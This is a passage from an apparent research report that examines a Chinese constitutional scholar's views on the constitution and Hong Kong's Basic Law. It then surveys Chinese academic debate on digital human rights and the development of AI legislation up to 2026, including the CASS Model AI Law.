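- **Constitutional legitimacy** comes from using the constitution to correct those rules when they are incomplete or fail to serve the political purpose.

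Mo thinks political goals need the support of law. Without it, he writes, "One Country, Two Systems" would remain "political speculation and empty talk". His historical example is the Seventeen-Article Agreement of 1951, under which the central government temporarily left Tibet's old social system in place. The agreement shows that one state can legally accommodate two systems, but it is less encouraging as evidence that law can guarantee such an arrangement, because this one collapsed in 1959. Mo blames the Tibetan elite for the collapse.

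He mainly argues against the idea that the Basic Law serves as Hong Kong's own constitution. He points out that on 4 April 1990 the NPC first decided to establish the region and only then passed the Basic Law. If it revoked the first decision, the Basic Law would have no territory to apply to. The argument shows that the Basic Law depends on the NPC and that, on Mo's reading, little would protect Hong Kong's system if the NPC changed its position.

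Mo's strongest evidence is a 2011 case in which Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal asked the Standing Committee about state immunity, the rule that limits when people can sue foreign states. The Standing Committee cited Article 89 of the constitution, which puts the State Council in charge of foreign affairs, and then interpreted the Basic Law in that light. Mo concludes that the constitution applies directly in Hong Kong. The case clearly shows the Standing Committee using the constitution to interpret the Basic Law. It provides less evidence about whether Hong Kong residents could rely on the constitution's rights in their own courts, because the court's question concerned a power of the central government.

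### Does this limit power or justify it?

In *Present Trends of Authoritarian Legality in China*, Crout gives reasons to be suspicious of scholarship like this. She argues that the Chinese leadership has built an "operational constitution" from selected legal texts, Party documents, speeches and academic work. Scholars help by supplying legal arguments for often vague political statements. State grants reward this kind of work, while censorship makes open disagreement risky.

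Crout describes constitutional scholarship in general, but Mo's paper on the special administrative regions fits her account closely. It builds a theory from Xi's 2022 speech and ends by supporting the central government's authority. Mo also took the subject of his 2024 Constitution Day speech in Hong Kong, the constitution and reform, from that year's official publicity campaign.

His work on emergency powers is the better evidence for seeing him as a reformer within the system. Xi's call for direct implementation was very general, and Mo used it to ask for specific rules on when and how the state may declare an emergency. Officials are more likely to listen to a proposal that helps them carry out an instruction than to one that accuses them of breaking the constitution. Mo also insists that the constitution's effect is legal in substance, which gives other lawyers an argument for holding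 officials to its text.

Mo's method works best when the leadership has left details open or wants tighter control over lower officials. It offers much less when the leadership is itself the problem, and Mo has become more cautious about such cases. In 2009 he wanted courts to help prevent a slide into autocracy, but by 2024 he was leaving the most sensitive constitutional conflicts to a Party group. Even the modest rules he wants for emergencies will need another round of legislation, because he asked for them after the Standing Committee had finished revising the Emergency Response Law.

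## How did he come to comment on digital and AI law, and what has he said?

It is unconfirmed whether Mo comments on AI law. Web and news searches under his name found no article, speech or interview by him on digital rights, algorithms or AI legislation, but they did not reach the institute's own website or the law journals' archives, so he may well have written on the subject. The most likely place to find his position is an article entitled 论数字权利的宪法保护 ("On the Constitutional Protection of Digital Rights"), probably from 2023, but neither his authorship nor its argument is confirmed.

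It is also unclear how he might have come to the subject. His staff profile from around the late 1990s lists no digital interests. No source shows that he was asked whether new rights need a constitutional basis, as a constitutional lawyer might be, or about pending bills, as the head of a law institute might be. Newspapers seeking comment on AI from the institute went to his colleagues. China Daily quoted Zhou Hui, a specialist in network and information law, in January 2026. That July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) carried an interview with Zhi Zhenfeng, a research fellow, but neither colleague's comments are evidence of Mo's opinions.

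### The dispute over digital human rights

Other constitutional scholars have argued at length about digital rights (数字权利), which are people's claims concerning data, networks and algorithms. Chinese statutes already contain some of these rights. Article 1037 of the Civil Code, for instance, lets people consult and copy the personal information that others hold about them, and ask for its correction or deletion. The scholars disagree about whether some digital rights are also human rights (数字人权), and whether the constitution protects them.

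Whether the right has a constitutional basis matters most when the state holds the data. A legislature can repeal a right that exists only in statute, but if the right also had a constitutional basis, reviewers would have grounds to object.

Much of the argument has been about "generations" of human rights. Human rights lawyers often distinguish a first generation of civil and political rights, a second of economic, social and cultural rights, and a third of collective rights such as the right to development. Ma Changshan wrote about a fourth generation in a 2019 article, which Yu Chengfeng cites when discussing privacy in *信息隐私权的宪法时刻* (2021). According to the summary in Southeast University's *国内外“数字人权的基本理论问题”学术动态* (2021), supporters of a fourth generation argue that the information revolution has changed human rights too deeply for them to fit the old scheme. Earlier writers on rights online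 had mostly denied that these rights were new. Zheng Ning, for example, thought in 2016 that rights were essentially the same online and offline, but that their different forms online made them worth studying.

Ma Changshan (2023), in *数字公民的身份确认及权利保障*, shifts the emphasis to the "digital citizen", meaning the digital expression of an ordinary citizen. He argues that technology has given people new abilities but distributed power unevenly. In his account, platforms push citizens to the margins, algorithms make decisions without them, and digital control turns them into objects. He wants legal recognition of digital citizenship, more inclusive digital democracy and better digital skills.

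Ma's account of the problem is more convincing than his proposal for a new legal status. If a city's welfare office used an algorithm to reject an application and would not explain why, the applicant would need reasons and a way to appeal. An ordinary citizen could have both, and it is not obvious what recognition as a digital citizen would add.

In *论“数字人权”不构成第四代人权*, Liu Zhiqiang rejects both a fourth generation of human rights and the concept of digital human rights itself. He accepts that people have rights over their data and thinks the Civil Code has settled that. He first objects that the existing three generations can accommodate any digital right that qualifies as a human right. He also thinks that digital human rights lack a moral foundation and that appeals to a "digital humanity" cannot supply one. Finally, he argues that they have no basis in the constitution's text and fail the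 tests of human dignity and basic necessity that an unlisted constitutional right would have to meet.

The argument about generations is mostly about classification, and the rejected welfare applicant would gain little whichever side won. Liu's constitutional argument has larger consequences, because if he is right, digital rights bind the state only as far as ordinary law provides.

Wu Dezhi (2024), in *数字人权再反思*, agrees that digital human rights are not a new generation of human rights but still finds the concept useful. In his view, digital technology has strengthened the structure of industrial society without replacing it. Modern society still consists of separate systems with different rules, such as politics and the economy. Digital human rights can stop one system from using technology to intrude on another or on a person's private life. A commercial credit score that determined whether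 someone could see a doctor would be such an intrusion. Wu therefore separates the question of whether these rights are new from the question of whether they are useful, while much of the debate conflates the two.

### Finding the right in the existing text

Zhang Xiang, whose work on constitutional review emphasises reasoning that lawmakers can use, starts from a narrower right. In *个人信息权的宪法（学）证成* (2022), he examines the Personal Information Protection Law, whose third draft added the words "in accordance with the constitution". The legislative materials did not properly explain which part of the constitution the drafters meant.

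He reads the clauses protecting correspondence and personal dignity in light of the clause on human rights, and derives from them a "bundle" of rights over personal information. People could use these rights to defend themselves against the state. The rights would also guide the interpretation of all other law, including the private law that governs companies. Protection would depend on the clause involved, so a private message and a shopping record could be treated differently.

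Zhang Xiang doubts that the right should amount to full control over one's data. Control usually depends on notice and consent, and a person who clicks through a long privacy policy consents without deciding much. He would instead protect the free development of personality. This would also cover the misuse of information that a company collected with permission, while leaving the data industry room to operate.

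At least for personal information, his argument weakens Liu's objection that the text offers no basis. Article 40 already protects correspondence, and much of the data people most want to keep private consists of messages. A right to internet access would be harder to derive from the same clauses. A scholar could consistently accept Zhang Xiang's right to personal information and reject the idea of a fourth generation.

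In *作为人权的个人信息权益*, Lu Zhenhao (2024) gives the human rights clause in Article 33 a larger role. He traces how the protection of dignity widened from the person to the home, then to correspondence and personal information. He also notes that China's human rights action plan for 2021–2025 lists personal information separately, among civil and political rights. This shows that the government is willing to use the language of human rights here, but an action plan is a policy document and does not give citizens a constitutional claim.

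Zheng Xianjun (2024), in *论数据权利保护的宪法规范逻辑*, worries that scholars may find a constitutional basis for data rights and still end up with a weak right. Some treat data protection mainly as a duty the state carries out through legislation, and Zheng objects that this neglects the citizen's defence against the state itself. Zheng argues that only a statute could restrict the right, and that the restriction would have to be proportionate and could not violate the dignity at the right's core. Zheng also separates data rights, which rest on personal autonomy, from digital rights, which have more to do with democracy online.

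Nobody can reliably say where Mo stands in this dispute without a confirmed text on the subject. His general theory would allow him to agree with Zhang Xiang or Lu, because under it reviewers can rely on principles such as respect for human rights. But the NPC Standing Committee would have to make the interpretation, and someone with the same theory could still agree with Liu that the committee should not read digital human rights into the constitutional text.

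### The state of AI legislation in 2026

China had no single AI law as of August 2026, according to Legal 500's guide for lawyers, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. Regulators have preferred a "small-incision" approach, in which each set of rules deals with one technology, use or risk. In a Guangming Daily commentary, *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, Fang Jianzhong (2026) traces the policy to a 2017 State Council plan that called for AI laws and ethical norms. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022 and addressed discrimination and the use of customers' data to charge them different prices. Rules on synthetic media and generative AI followed. In April 2026 the authorities issued measures on AI companions, which Roeingh (2026) describes in *Love, Simulated* as chatbots designed for personal and emotionally intense conversation.

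Narrow rules let regulators respond quickly but leave gaps between subjects, some of which the courts have had to address. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes. According to Xinhua's (2026) report on the guidance, *法治护航 让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳*, using AI to create and publish someone's recognisable likeness without consent violates that person's rights, as does cloning a recognisable voice. If a chatbot generates defamatory content by itself, its provider becomes liable if it fails to act promptly after the victim gives notice. A victim of a sexual deepfake can ask a court to order the user to stop and the platform to intervene before the damage spreads.

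Fang welcomes the guidance but says it leaves several questions without a definite answer. These include whether copyright protects AI-generated work, whether training a model on other people's writing infringes their rights, and how far developers of open models can escape liability.

The guidance also deals with civil disputes, so it mainly helps people with claims against other users and companies. It offers much less to someone with a complaint about a government database, where Zhang Xiang's and Zheng's arguments for a right against the state would matter most.

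Officials have been moving towards broader legislation for some time. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, the State Council announced it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), a discussion among specialists in Chinese technology policy. In October 2025 the Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan called for better AI laws and ethical standards. In May 2026 the State Council said it was working on "comprehensive legislation", according to Phoebe Zhang's *Surge in AI-related court cases* (2026).

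It is unclear whether the "comprehensive" programme will consist of one general law or several coordinated ones. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reports that Wang Hongyu, a senior legislative official, has signalled new priorities while keeping to earlier policy thinking. The State Council's first announcement had also produced no AI law three years later, so a promise to draft one is little indication of when it will be passed.

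Scholars also disagree about how to design an AI law. Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, called in September 2026 for faster work on a basic AI law, as 陈 (2026) reported in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*. He argued that AI systems increasingly act in the world as well as process information, and he wanted rules on the identity, authorisation and records of AI agents. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, warns against building a law around a list of dangers. It traces many of these dangers to a single mismatch between what a system can do and the intelligence that guides it, and argues that regulators should match both to the task.

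### The CASS Model AI Law

A research group at CASS produced its own draft well before the official work had yielded a bill. The group was part of a research project on the state of AI ethics review in China. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) presents version 1.0 of the group's Model Law as an "expert suggestion draft" from August 2023 and describes it as an unofficial document by scholars. The draft was not a government bill and had no legal force.

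By 2024 the group had reached version 2.0 and faced a competing proposal from other scholars. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, by Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun, set out when developers, providers and users would be liable for misuse. It would allow developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases and would protect some content that people create with AI. A journal symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), brought Zhang and Yang together with Zhou Hui of CASS. The editors observed that most scholars now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and detailed rules.

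In a December 2024 lecture, which Nanchang University (2025) described in *人工智能立法*, Zhou gave some of his own reasons for legislating. He thought that ethics review was too abstract and too dependent on individual cases, that leading companies lacked practical guidance, and that the experts involved were not representative or neutral enough. He therefore favoured clearer rules, and his proposals included a designated AI authority, a "negative list" of activities that would need a licence, and support for open-source development.

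No source found so far shows that Mo had a part in the Model Law, though only a full list of the research group's members could rule it out. His directorship isn't evidence that he did, because he may not yet have been director when the first version appeared.
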